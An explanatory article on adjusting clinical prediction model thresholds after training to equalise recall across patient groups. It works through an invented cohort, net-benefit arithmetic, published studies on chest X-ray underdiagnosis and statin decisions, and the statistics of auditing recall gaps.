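# Adjusting clinical model scores after training to equalise recall across patient groups

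## Recall, thresholds and patient groups

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. Hospitals use such models to decide, for instance, which inpatients to check for sepsis or which X-rays a radiologist should read first. A model that works well on average can still miss a larger share of true cases in one group of patients than in another, whether the groups differ by sex, age, race or insurance. One remedy is to shift the scores or move the alert threshold for one group until the model finds the same share of true cases in each. Computer scientists call this post-processing. It appeals to hospitals because they don't have to retrain the model, but critics object that two patients with the same score may then get different treatment.

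### From a score to a flag

The model gives each patient a score, which clinicians usually read as the probability of the outcome. The hospital sets a threshold and flags every patient whose score is at or above it. The flag should lead to an action such as a scan or a referral.

Choosing the threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%. At 10% the odds of cancer are one to nine, so a surgeon who acts on that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. At 20%, the surgeon accepts up to four. Opinions on the right threshold vary widely,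 and clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range for ADNEX between 5% and 40%.

The threshold puts each patient in one of four categories. A true positive is a patient with the condition who is flagged. A false negative is a patient with the condition who is not flagged, and this error matters most for what follows. A false positive is a patient without the condition who is flagged, and a true negative is a patient without the condition who is not flagged.

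### An invented cohort

Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and flags everyone who scores 0.20 or above. These numbers are made up but realistic.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 640 | 120 | 760 |
| False negatives | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| False positives | 1,080 | 180 | 1,260 |
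| True negatives | 6,120 | 1,620 | 7,740 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Precision | 37.2% | 40.0% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 87.0% | 85.0% |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has or will have the condition, here 10% in both groups. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. Clinicians tend to call it sensitivity, and computer scientists also call it the true positive rate. Recall is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The model therefore misses 20% of true cases in A and 40% in B, so it is twice as likely to miss a true case in B.

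The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Group B does slightly better than group A on both measures, which is a reason not to judge a model's treatment of a group by an arbitrarily chosen measure.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading here. It is 85.0% overall and higher in group B, the group with the lower recall. A model that flagged nobody would classify all 9,000 healthy patients correctly and reach 90% accuracy. The cardiology guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equal errors, but choosing a threshold of 0.20 implies that a miss is about four times as bad. Van Calster and colleagues call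 a measure "improper" when a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right probabilities, and they class accuracy as improper at any threshold other than 0.5 or the prevalence. Recall can also mislead, since flagging everybody would raise it to 100%.

Calibration concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. In a calibrated model, 20% of the patients with a score of 20% have the condition. Ranking is a separate property, which describes how reliably sick patients score higher than healthy ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

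Recall depends on the threshold as well as on the scores. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the threshold by holding a chest X-ray model's scores fixed and changing only the thresholds for rare findings. They used the same new thresholds for every patient, chosen to raise recall in the worst-served group while keeping precision above 5%. On 78,946 test studies from a Boston hospital, the share of rare findings that the model missed fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, and in the worst-served racial group from 94.5% to 88.0%. These miss rates are still very high. The number of rare findings the model flagged tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 studies.

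*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined the two fairness criteria that most later work uses. Equal opportunity requires recall to be the same in every group. Equalised odds requires both recall and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. In the paper's running example of lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In a hospital, it means that sick patients have the same chance of being flagged whatever their group. The invented cohort meets neither equal opportunity nor equalised odds.

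### Why recall differs when nobody intended it

Recall can differ between groups even with the best model that the data allow. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out how an ideal predictor would behave under several patterns of difference between groups. That predictor is guaranteed equal recall and equal false positive rates in only one pattern, where the condition looks the same in every group but is more common in one, and only if the model does not use group membership as an input.

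A small example, separate from the cohort, shows how recall can differ between groups even when the model is perfectly calibrated in both. The model gives every patient a score of either 10% or 40% and flags those above a threshold of 20%. In one clinic, 500 patients score 10% and 500 score 40%. The first 500 include 50 cases and the second 500 include 200, so the model flags 200 of 250 cases and recall is 80%. In another clinic, 900 patients score 10% and 100 score 40%, which gives 90 cases below the threshold and 40 above it, so recall is 31%. A given score means the same risk in both clinics, but the second clinic has a larger share of its cases among patients who score below the threshold.

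Differences in prevalence often produce this pattern. Earlier work found that models predicting depression had markedly higher recall for women than for men. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) attributes this gap to prevalence, since women are about twice as likely as men to develop depression. The lower prevalence among men does not make depression any less severe in the men these models miss.

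In the invented cohort, prevalence is 10% in both groups, so it can't explain group B's lower recall. One possible cause is sparse records. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* that poorer patients may have less access to care and therefore less data in their electronic records. When a record contains little information about a patient, a calibrated score has to stay close to the average for similar patients. If that average is 10% and the threshold is 20%, most of these patients, sick or healthy, will score too low to be flagged. That would lower both recall and the false positive rate, which matches the pattern in group B. Records can also be inaccurate. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients, and any model that uses their readings inherits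 the error.

Training data may also contain too few patients from a group for the model to learn how the condition presents in them. Dang and colleagues cite models for postpartum depression that underdiagnosed Black women for this reason. However, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) cites earlier evidence that balancing the groups in the training set does not remove every difference in performance. Some cases may also be harder to classify. The same paper considers the suggestion that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed on a chest X-ray, a problem radiologists know from reading women's images. This is a plausible explanation for a model's lower performance in women, but it is far from settled.

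The last cause, outcome labels that are faulty in a way that differs between groups, is the most awkward because it distorts both the model and the measure used to check it. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) cites the well-known finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about a model that American health systems used to predict patients' future health needs. Its developers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were, and the model underestimated their needs. Such a model could have equal recall for high-cost patients in both groups and still miss more of the sick patients in one of them.

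### The chest X-ray study of 2021

The best-known documented case of unequal recall is now old, but the argument it started is still instructive. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image classifier of the time on each of three public X-ray collections, and then on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They focused on the "no finding" output, which means that the model detects no disease. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with disease who get that label, which equals one minus the recall for disease of any kind.

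The model used a single threshold for all patients. In the Boston collection, the only one with data on race and insurance, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, however, it missed disease most often in men and patients over 80. This exception may not mean much, because that hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its doctors are studying, and its test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

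The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was biased towards predicting "healthy" specifically for under-served patients, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, offered a simpler explanation, that a single threshold produces this pattern whenever groups differ in age and in how much disease they have. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

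Their other objection, which is more fundamental, concerns the test data. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the test images came from the same pool as the training images. If doctors had been overlooking disease in some group, a model that reproduced their errors would score well on the test, while a model that detected the overlooked disease would score worse for doing so. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair, and the 2021 paper concedes that its labels are not an unbiased ground truth. The gap in measured recall is well supported, but the study could not determine what caused it or how closely it matches the gap in actual missed disease.

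The problem persists in newer models. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it matched or beat board-certified radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did. Radiologists supplied the reference labels for those images, which weakens the objection about software-made labels, but the objection about thresholds still applies because the researchers chose the cut-off for overall performance.

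Better ranking is no dependable cure either. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three ways of fitting a more recent X-ray model to eight labelling tasks. The most elaborate had the best AUROC on all eight but did not consistently narrow the differences between groups. (AUROC involves no threshold, so this bears on recall only indirectly.)

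### Changing the data, the training or the output

Developers can try to reduce a gap at three stages. Before training, they can change the data, for example by collecting data from more patients in a small group or by giving that group's records extra weight. During training, they can change the learning algorithm to penalise unequal errors. After training, they can change the model's scores or the decisions based on them.

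A hospital that bought its model can often adjust only the model's output. Many American hospitals get their predictive models from the company that supplies their records system, and they receive only the scores. Dang and colleagues note that changing the data requires the original training records, which privacy rules may put out of reach, and that changing the algorithm requires access to it, plus the money and skill to retrain. Adjusting the output requires none of these and works with any type of model. Hardt and colleagues showed that the adjustment can be fitted using a sample of patients with known scores, groups and true outcomes, and then applied using only each new patient's score and group.

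How much adjusting thresholds can help depends on what caused the recall gap. Bernhardt and colleagues list adjusted thresholds among the workable remedies when groups differ in their make-up or in prevalence. They think relabelling the data is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, when one group's labels are wrong. Adjusting thresholds can partly help when records are thin or images are hard to read. A lower threshold for group B would catch some of the 80 cases that the model now misses, but B's scores would carry no more information, and some of the new flags would go to healthy people.

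## Deciding whether recall should be equal

Whether the extra flags in group B would be worth having depends on how much a flag helps a sick patient and how much it harms a healthy one. The hospital should settle this before it changes any threshold, because software can equalise recall for any tool, even when equal recall is the wrong aim.

### The case for equal recall

If a flag leads to something helpful, such as an earlier scan, and does little harm to healthy patients, then the main harm the tool can do is to miss a case. In the invented cohort, a sick patient in group A has an 80% chance of getting the help, while an equally sick patient in group B has a 60% chance. If people with equal need have an equal claim on the hospital's attention, this difference needs a justification, and it is hard to think of one that the sick patient in B ought to accept. Recall fits this claim better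 than other measures because it counts only people who are ill. Precision counts only patients the model has flagged, so it leaves out a woman whose cancer the model missed.

Hardt and colleagues also argued, on practical grounds, that a developer who must equalise error rates has a reason to collect better data on the group for which the model performs worst. This argument is weaker when the hospital bought its model, because the hospital can close the gap by moving a threshold without telling the developer. A developer can also equalise error rates by making predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) showed this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, using Florida court records and a model of violent reoffending. They blurred the scores of Black defendants until the false positive rate matched that of white defendants, which lowered the AUROC for Black defendants from 0.76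 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

Public opinion does not settle whether recall should be equal. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people to rate the fairness of hypothetical cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they knew nothing about performance in each group, or knew that it was the same. When they learned that models trained separately on each group performed differently, they tended to rate a model as fairer if it kept that difference. This second preference is odd, since one of the alternatives gave both groups the higher accuracy. The study also tested accuracy rather than recall, and it recruited participants through university mailing lists and data-science groups. A committee can conclude at most that people's views depend on why they think the gap exists.

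### What a threshold of 0.20 implies

The case against starts from the reason for having a threshold at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold from the consequences of a decision. Call what a sick patient gains from a flag the benefit, and what a healthy patient loses the harm. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected gain from a flag is

r × benefit − (1 − r) × harm

and this is positive when r is greater than harm / (harm + benefit). If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. In 2023 Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues published a much longer version of the paper, which uses diabetes screening as an example. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, a doctor should test anyone with a risk of at least 2%.

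This formula does not include the patient's group. If the scores are right and the benefit and harm are the same for everybody, a single threshold is best for each patient, and therefore for each group and the hospital as a whole.

Net benefit turns the same reasoning into a measure of a whole policy. It equals the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, after multiplying the false positives by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold that reflects the balance of benefit and harm. (Researchers usually divide by the number of patients, but counts are easier to follow here.) At 0.20 the weight is 0.20 / 0.80, so a false positive costs a quarter of what a true positive is worth. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.12 would bring its recall up to group A's 80%, with these results:

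| Group B | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 120 | 160 | +40 |
| False positives | 180 | 396 | +216 |
| Recall | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 22% | +12 points |
| False positives × 0.25 | 45 | 99 | +54 |
| Net benefit | 75 | 61 | −14 |

The change is 40 − 54 = −14, which is as bad as missing 14 more cases with no change in false alarms. Group A is unaffected, so the whole loss falls on group B, which the hospital meant to help. The 256 newly flagged patients all score between 0.12 and 0.20, and 40 of them (15.6%) have the condition. By the hospital's valuation, each of them can expect to lose a little from being flagged. The hospital would also treat patients of equal risk differently, since it would flag a patient in B who scores 0.15 but not a patient in A with the same score.

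The −14 depends on the 0.20 threshold. Some readers will think that finding 40 people with a serious illness outweighs 216 unnecessary scans. They may be right, but if so, the 0.20 threshold is too high. The change breaks even if a found case is worth 5.4 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of 15.6%. Anyone who values a found case that highly should want a lower threshold in group A as well.

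This also weakens the argument for equalising recall when flags are helpful and low-burden. If a flag barely burdens a healthy patient, the right shared threshold is very low, so the tool flags most of the cases in every group. Group thresholds may therefore be least needed in the tools where equal recall has the most moral appeal.

### Inframarginality

The two clinics in the earlier example had very different recall, although they shared a threshold and the model was calibrated in both. Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, and the patients just above and just below it show what standard the hospital applies. Recall also depends on cases far from the threshold, so it can differ between clinics that apply the same standard.

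For example, suppose the hospital extends the tool to another 1,000 patients in group B, who all score 5%, and 50 of them have the condition. The model flags none of them. Recall in B falls from 60% to 48%, because the model now finds 120 of 250 cases, even though no earlier patient was treated differently and every score is still correct. A model would be sure to avoid this problem only if it predicted every outcome correctly and scored everyone 0 or 1.

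Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the effect with a survey of about 15,000 American adults, in which diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than white Americans (9%). At a recommended screening threshold of 1.5% risk, doctors would test 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans, including 79% and 67% of those without diabetes. Testing 75% of each group would require a threshold of about 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then go without a test, and some white Americans at low risk would have unnecessary tests. This example equalises the share of people tested rather than recall, but recall depends on the same distributions of risk.

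A recall gap can still be harmful. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a certain margin, more accurate classifiers suffer less from inframarginality, and that this holds within each group. Better information about group B would probably shrink the gap, so a developer should not use inframarginality as an excuse to stop looking for that information.

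### Evidence from statin decisions

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the case for a shared threshold on a real clinical decision. They used American insurance claims to predict heart attacks, strokes and fatal heart disease over ten years in patients aged 40 to 75 who had never taken a statin. Guidelines use risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20% to decide who should start a statin. With ordinary training, recall and the false positive rate were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with how often each group had these events.

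The researchers then added a penalty for unequal error rates during training. A strong penalty made the error rates nearly equal but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from the penalty distorting the scores, so that a score of 7.5% no longer meant a risk of 7.5%. When the researchers moved the thresholds to correct for this, they recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the differences in error rates returned.

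Mild penalties did little damage, and at the 20% threshold they may have helped slightly, because the original model overestimated risk and the penalty happened to correct some of the error. Once the researchers adjusted thresholds for miscalibration, however, no alternative beat ordinary training in any group. The experiment changed the training rather than the thresholds, so it is only indirect evidence about post-processing, but both methods can move decisions away from the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

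Pfohl and colleagues limit their conclusion to certain conditions. The recorded outcome must be equally reliable in every group, the hospital must be free to choose its threshold, and a flag must bring the same benefit and harm to patients of equal risk, regardless of group. The scores must also be calibrated in each group, or the hospital must correct for the miscalibration. Hospitals often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

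### When the recorded outcome is wrong

If 12 of the 216 extra false positives in group B did have the condition but were never diagnosed, the lower threshold would find 52 more cases but also raise 204 false alarms. Net benefit would then change by 52 − 51 = +1, so 12 undiagnosed patients are enough to reverse the result. That number is plausible if people in group B have more trouble seeing a doctor, and the hospital can't check it using the same records.

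Faulty records do not always favour equal recall, as a case that Obermeyer and colleagues made famous in 2019 shows. In that case, healthcare costs stood in for need, and the data came from a programme that gives extra support to patients with complex illnesses. Corbett-Davies and colleagues analysed a synthetic version closely matching the real records, with about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. They trained a model to predict which patients would be among the most expensive tenth, and assumed that the programme had room for 2% of patients, or about 1,000 people. The scores were well calibrated for cost in both groups.

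| Rule for filling the places | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 758 | 205 |
| Equal recall for high cost | 747 | 113 |

Equalising recall cut the number of Black patients selected by almost half. Black patients in these data were more likely to have high costs, so the model's recall was already higher for them, and equalising it meant setting a higher threshold for them. Yet among patients with similar predicted costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more active chronic conditions, so costs already understated the needs of the group that lost places.

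The direction of the adjustment depended on the patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the model had lower recall for Black patients, so equalising recall enrolled more of them. A committee can't predict how a faulty outcome will affect the direction of the adjustment.

Obermeyer and colleagues proposed predicting health instead of cost. A hospital that can't retrain its model can still measure recall against a better outcome, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and fit any adjustment to that outcome. Pfohl and colleagues recommend working out how the error arose, then judging fairness against an outcome that plausibly doesn't have the same error.

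### When staffing set the threshold

A hospital may have chosen the 0.20 threshold only because it produces as many flags as the nurses can handle. In that case, the weight of a quarter doesn't reflect anyone's view of benefit and harm. Suppose the clinicians would accept nine false alarms for each case found, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.10. The change in group B is then worth 40 − 216/9 = +16, and the newly flagged patients can expect to benefit.

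But if the nurses only have time for the 2,020 flags that the shared threshold produces, the hospital must drop 256 of them to make room for the new ones in B. Dropping the lowest-scoring flagged patients in A loses the fewest cases. These patients all score at least 0.20, so about 51 or more of them have the condition, compared with the 40 extra cases found in B. A smaller swap would be enough to equalise recall, since recall in A falls at the same time, but it would also reduce the total number of cases found, for the same reason. With a fixed number of flags, the hospital finds the most cases by ranking everyone by risk.

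The earlier objection was that, with room for everyone, the lower threshold made group B worse off by the hospital's own valuation. Under a staffing limit, the objection is that it moves help from A to B and finds fewer cases in total, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is worth doing. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers may give some groups priority when resources are short. The 2023 version adds that the best compromises between two goals, such as finding expensive patients and enrolling more Black patients, can involve separate thresholds. The objection there is that equal recall selects one of many possible compromises without a clear reason for preferring it. A defender could answer that giving people with equal need an equal chance at a scarce service is a reason, and one patients can understand. That seems a fair reply, provided the hospital admits how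 many fewer cases it expects to find.

### When groups benefit differently

The calculation so far gives a found case the same value in both groups. If a found case in B were worth 1.35 times as much as one in A, the 40 extra cases would be worth 54 cases in A, and the change would break even. A found case in B could be worth more if patients in B tend to reach hospital later, so that an early flag helps them more. With an infectious disease, finding a case also protects the people around the patient, which may matter more in a group that lives in crowded housing.

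A threshold of 0.12 would be best for group B if each case found there were worth about 7.3 false alarms instead of four. Separate thresholds would then raise net benefit, which would justify them without any appeal to equal recall. However, the threshold that best reflected the benefit would equalise recall only by coincidence.

Differences in benefit can also justify a higher threshold for one group. In the statin study, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%. Under this kind of model, if the drug worked half as well in one group and did the same harm, that group's threshold should be twice as high. The sickest patients also do not always gain the most. In the reworked care-programme data, the estimated benefit of enrolling had almost no correlation with the number of chronic conditions (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).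 The benefit estimates come from a simple regression, so this result is only suggestive.

The formula gives a perverse result when patients in group B benefit less because the hospital serves them badly. If they wait months for the follow-up scan, each flag helps them less, so a strict calculation of net benefit would set a higher threshold for them and flag fewer of them. The hospital should shorten the wait before it uses their poor results to justify a higher threshold.

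### Does fairness require calibration?

Both sides want to treat like cases alike, but they disagree about what makes two patients alike. Supporters of a shared threshold consider two patients alike if the hospital has equally strong evidence that they are ill. Supporters of equal recall go by need, so they consider two patients alike if both are ill, whether or not the hospital can tell.

If the evidence is what matters, calibration looks essential. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model that does not use race. A score of 1.5% from this model corresponds to a real risk of about 1% in white patients and 3% in Asian patients, so a shared threshold on the score holds the two groups to different standards. Supporters of a shared standard should here favour separate thresholds on the score, because these would restore a single threshold on actual risk. (The law may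 limit how a hospital does this.)

It is less clear how well calibrated scores must be for fairness. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a single yes-or-no decision needs correct scores only around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, the flags are as good as the scores allow if patients who score above 0.20 have risks above 20% and patients who score below it have risks below 20%. This is true even if patients who score 0.70 have a risk of only 50%. Clinicians who read the score itself, or who may later change the threshold, also need scores to be correct further from the threshold.

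Calibration is also a weak guarantee. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and scores everyone by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Carelessness can have a similar effect. In the 2023 version, adding errors to the age and weight data for Asian patients left the new risk estimates calibrated but bunched around the average. The share of Asian patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%.

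In that example the average was above the threshold, so poor data led to unnecessary tests. Poor data in group B, where the average is below the threshold, would instead leave sick patients unflagged. A patient the model missed because her chart was nearly empty has a legitimate complaint, even though her score was calibrated. She was at "equal risk" with healthier people only in the sense that the hospital knew too little to tell them apart.

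However, her complaint is mainly about missing information, which a lower threshold does not supply. A blood test or a short questionnaire for patients with sparse records might find her at a lower cost. A recall gap is therefore a good reason to investigate a tool, but on its own a weak reason to change the threshold. The argument for changing it is much stronger if the investigation finds that the worse-served group has undiagnosed cases, has scores that understate its risk, or benefits more from being diagnosed.

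### Questions for a committee

- What happens to a patient after a flag, and what does a healthy patient lose by it? A phone call and an operation call for very different thresholds.
- Who chose the present threshold, and why? If nobody can say how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found, the committee should ask the clinicians and some patients before it calculates net benefit.
- Among patients in each group who score just below the threshold, how many turn out to have the condition? If the share in B is above the threshold, the scores understate B's risk, and a lower threshold for B would apply the same standard to both groups.
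- What does the recorded outcome actually measure? The committee should ask who in group B could be ill without appearing in it, and whether a sample of charts or a second test could give a rough count.
- Would extra flags in one group take a scan or an appointment away from someone else? If so, how many cases would the hospital miss in the other group, and is it willing to publish that number?
- Does treatment work equally well in both groups, and do flagged patients in B receive it as quickly as those in A?
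- What did the hospital know about the patients in B whom the model missed? If their records were thin, what would it cost to fill them in?
- If the gap remains after all this, would a lower threshold for everyone find enough of the missed cases?

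## Measuring the recall gap

A committee can't answer most of those questions until it knows that the gap is real and roughly how large it is. Recall is simple to calculate, but deciding who counts as a case and finding enough cases are harder.

### Setting up the audit

The hospital should write down the outcome, the time window and the threshold before anyone sees results by group. For a readmission model, the outcome might be an unplanned return to any hospital in the state within 30 days of discharge. The threshold should be the one staff use, because recall changes with the threshold.

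Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, describe an audit at Stanford that took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. They checked two models that predict death within a year, which doctors use to choose which patients to talk to about their wishes for care. They couldn't retrieve past scores from the model sold by Epic, a medical records company. For cancer inpatients, they therefore compared scores from one day in June 2021 with outcome labels from August 2021 to March 2022, by which time a patient's condition could have changed a lot. A hospital that plans an audit should start saving dated scores well in advance.

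Waiting for deaths would also have taken too long, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care). In earlier studies, this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within 12 months. The audit therefore measured agreement with doctors more than recall for deaths.

The analysis also needs rules for repeat visits and missing scores. Admissions of the same patient are not independent, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. If the model can't score a patient who has the condition, the hospital should normally count that case as missed, since nobody flagged it. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, a study of tools for detecting a rare heart disease, includes a check of this kind that assigns a score of 0 to patients without one.

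The hospital then splits its patients into one part for fitting an adjustment and another for testing it, keeping all of a patient's visits in the same part. A threshold chosen to equalise recall in one sample is almost guaranteed to do so in that sample, partly because it fits the sample's random variation, so the adjustment must be tested on patients who were not used to fit it. The drawback is that fewer cases remain for testing. If half of group B's 200 cases go to fitting, only 100 are left.

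### How far chance can move the result

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For a recall of p measured on n cases, it is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of cases, meaning patients who have the condition. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a test of audit methods on synthetic patients, likewise notes that the precision of a comparison between groups depends on the number of cases in the smaller group. Group B has 2,000 patients but only 200 cases, so its recall of 60% has an interval of about plus or minus 7 points.

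| Cases | Patients needed at 10% prevalence | 95% interval around a recall of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | ± 15 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ± 10 points |
| 200 | 2,000 | ± 7 points |
| 400 | 4,000 | ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ± 3 points |

The estimated gap is less certain than either group's recall because it combines the error from both. Halving the width of its interval takes four times as many cases. In the invented cohort, the gap of 20 points has an interval of 13 to 27. With a fifth of the data (160 cases in A and 40 in B), the interval would run from 4 to 36, which is too wide to show whether the problem is trivial or severe.

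Confirming that a hospital has met a target such as "a gap under 5 points" requires far more data than most hospitals have for a small group. Suppose the hospital adjusts B's threshold and then measures recall of 80% in both groups, on 800 and 200 new cases. The interval for the gap would still be plus or minus 6 points, so the hospital could not rule out a gap above its target. If it measured a gap of 2 points, it would need about 1,370 cases in each group to be confident that the true gap was under 5 points.

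Failing to detect a gap is weak evidence that none exists. With 800 cases in one group and 200 in the other, a test would detect a true 5-point gap in recall (80% against 75%) only about a third of the time. Roy and colleagues note that an audit can find no disparity because there is none, because it looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. An audit report should therefore give the number of cases and the confidence interval. Matos and colleagues found that most fairness measures proposed for clinical models come without confidence intervals.

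The simple formula fails when a group has very few cases. If the model finds none of 13, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that recall is certain to be zero. The Stanford team used resampling instead and got the same zero-width interval. For a group in which the model found 1 case of 10, their interval ran from −13% to 20%, although recall cannot be negative. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for recall, avoids both problems. It gives 0% to 23% for none of 13, and 2% to 40% for 1 of 10.

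### Which gap to report

With two groups there is only one gap. With more, the hospital can compare each group with a reference group chosen in advance, such as the largest, or with all other patients, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* does. It shouldn't compare a group with the whole population, because that population includes the group itself, which makes the gap look smaller. In the invented cohort, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16.

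Reporting the largest gap between any two groups avoids having to choose a reference group, but chance inflates that gap. If five groups had 40 cases each and the same true recall of 60%, the largest measured gap would average about 18 percentage points. Testing many groups also produces false discoveries, so the 2026 paper applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off for significance by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a p-value would have to be below 0.0025 instead of 0.05.

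The hospital should calculate an interval for the recall gap itself. Auditors often conclude that there is no difference if the two groups' intervals overlap, which is too lenient. In the smaller version of the cohort, the intervals for A (74% to 86%) and B (45% to 75%) overlap slightly, even though the interval for the gap excludes zero.

It also has to decide whether to adjust for differences between the groups. The model in *Prediction of Influenza Complications* had significantly higher recall for white patients than for Black patients. After the researchers matched the groups by age, recall was 41.6% for white patients and 40.3% for Black patients, a difference that chance could explain. A gap remained between white and Asian patients after matching (40.0% against 26.4%), but the interval for Asian patients ran from 15% to 38%. Matching helps to find the cause of a gap, but the unmatched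 figure still belongs in the report because the hospital misses those patients even if age explains the gap.

Matos and colleagues recommend reporting the recall gap alongside the gap in false positive rates. They also argue that each group's performance should be judged acceptable or not in itself, because a 10-point gap can mean something very different when performance is high than when it is low.

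### Cases missing from the records

More data narrows the confidence interval, but it doesn't correct errors in which patients are recorded as cases. These errors can occur even when everyone agrees on the right outcome, so they are a separate problem from using a poor proxy, such as measuring healthcare need by healthcare cost.

Some people have the condition but never get a diagnosis. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared records from the University of California, Los Angeles with the prevalence expected from long-running cohort studies. Doctors had recorded Alzheimer's disease in 4.3% of white patients, against an expected 10%, and in 5.8% of African American patients, against an expected 18.6%. On these figures, the records contained about 43% of the expected cases among white patients and 31% among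 African American patients.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the expected figures come from other populations. When the researchers also counted patients whose other diagnoses or medications suggested Alzheimer's disease, the percentages rose to about 19% and 22%. Both methods show that many cases are missing, but they give different estimates of how unequal the shortfall is between groups.

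If group B had 100 undiagnosed cases besides its 200 recorded ones, its true recall could be anywhere from 40%, if the model flagged none of them, to 73%, if it flagged them all. The measured 60% would be right only if the model flagged undiagnosed cases as often as diagnosed ones, which seems optimistic because people who rarely see a doctor tend to have sparse records.

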